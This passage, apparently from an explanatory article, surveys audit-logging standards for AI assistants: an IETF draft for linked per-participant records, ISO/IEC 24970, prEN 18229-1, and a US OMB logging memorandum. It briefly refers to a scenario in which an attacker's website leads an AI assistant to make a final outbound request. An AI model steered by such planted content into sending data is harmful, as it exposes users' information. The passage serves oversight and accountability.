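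Another IETF draft proposes that each participant in a task write its own audit record and pass along shared details so that auditors can connect the records. Logging by an independent third party would be optional. Auditors could then link the mail service's record to the AI provider's. The attacker's website would not take part, so the provider would still have to record the final request.

An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Either could settle which fields a log needs, though European rules require logging only for high-risk systems.

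Government purchasing may have an effect sooner, as it did with Microsoft's logs. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to collect logs that show the source and destination of network traffic and the amount and type of data affected in an incident. It covers systems that companies operate for agencies, which could include an AI assistant. The destination address may identify only a server, so an agency would have to ask separately for full web addresses. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November.
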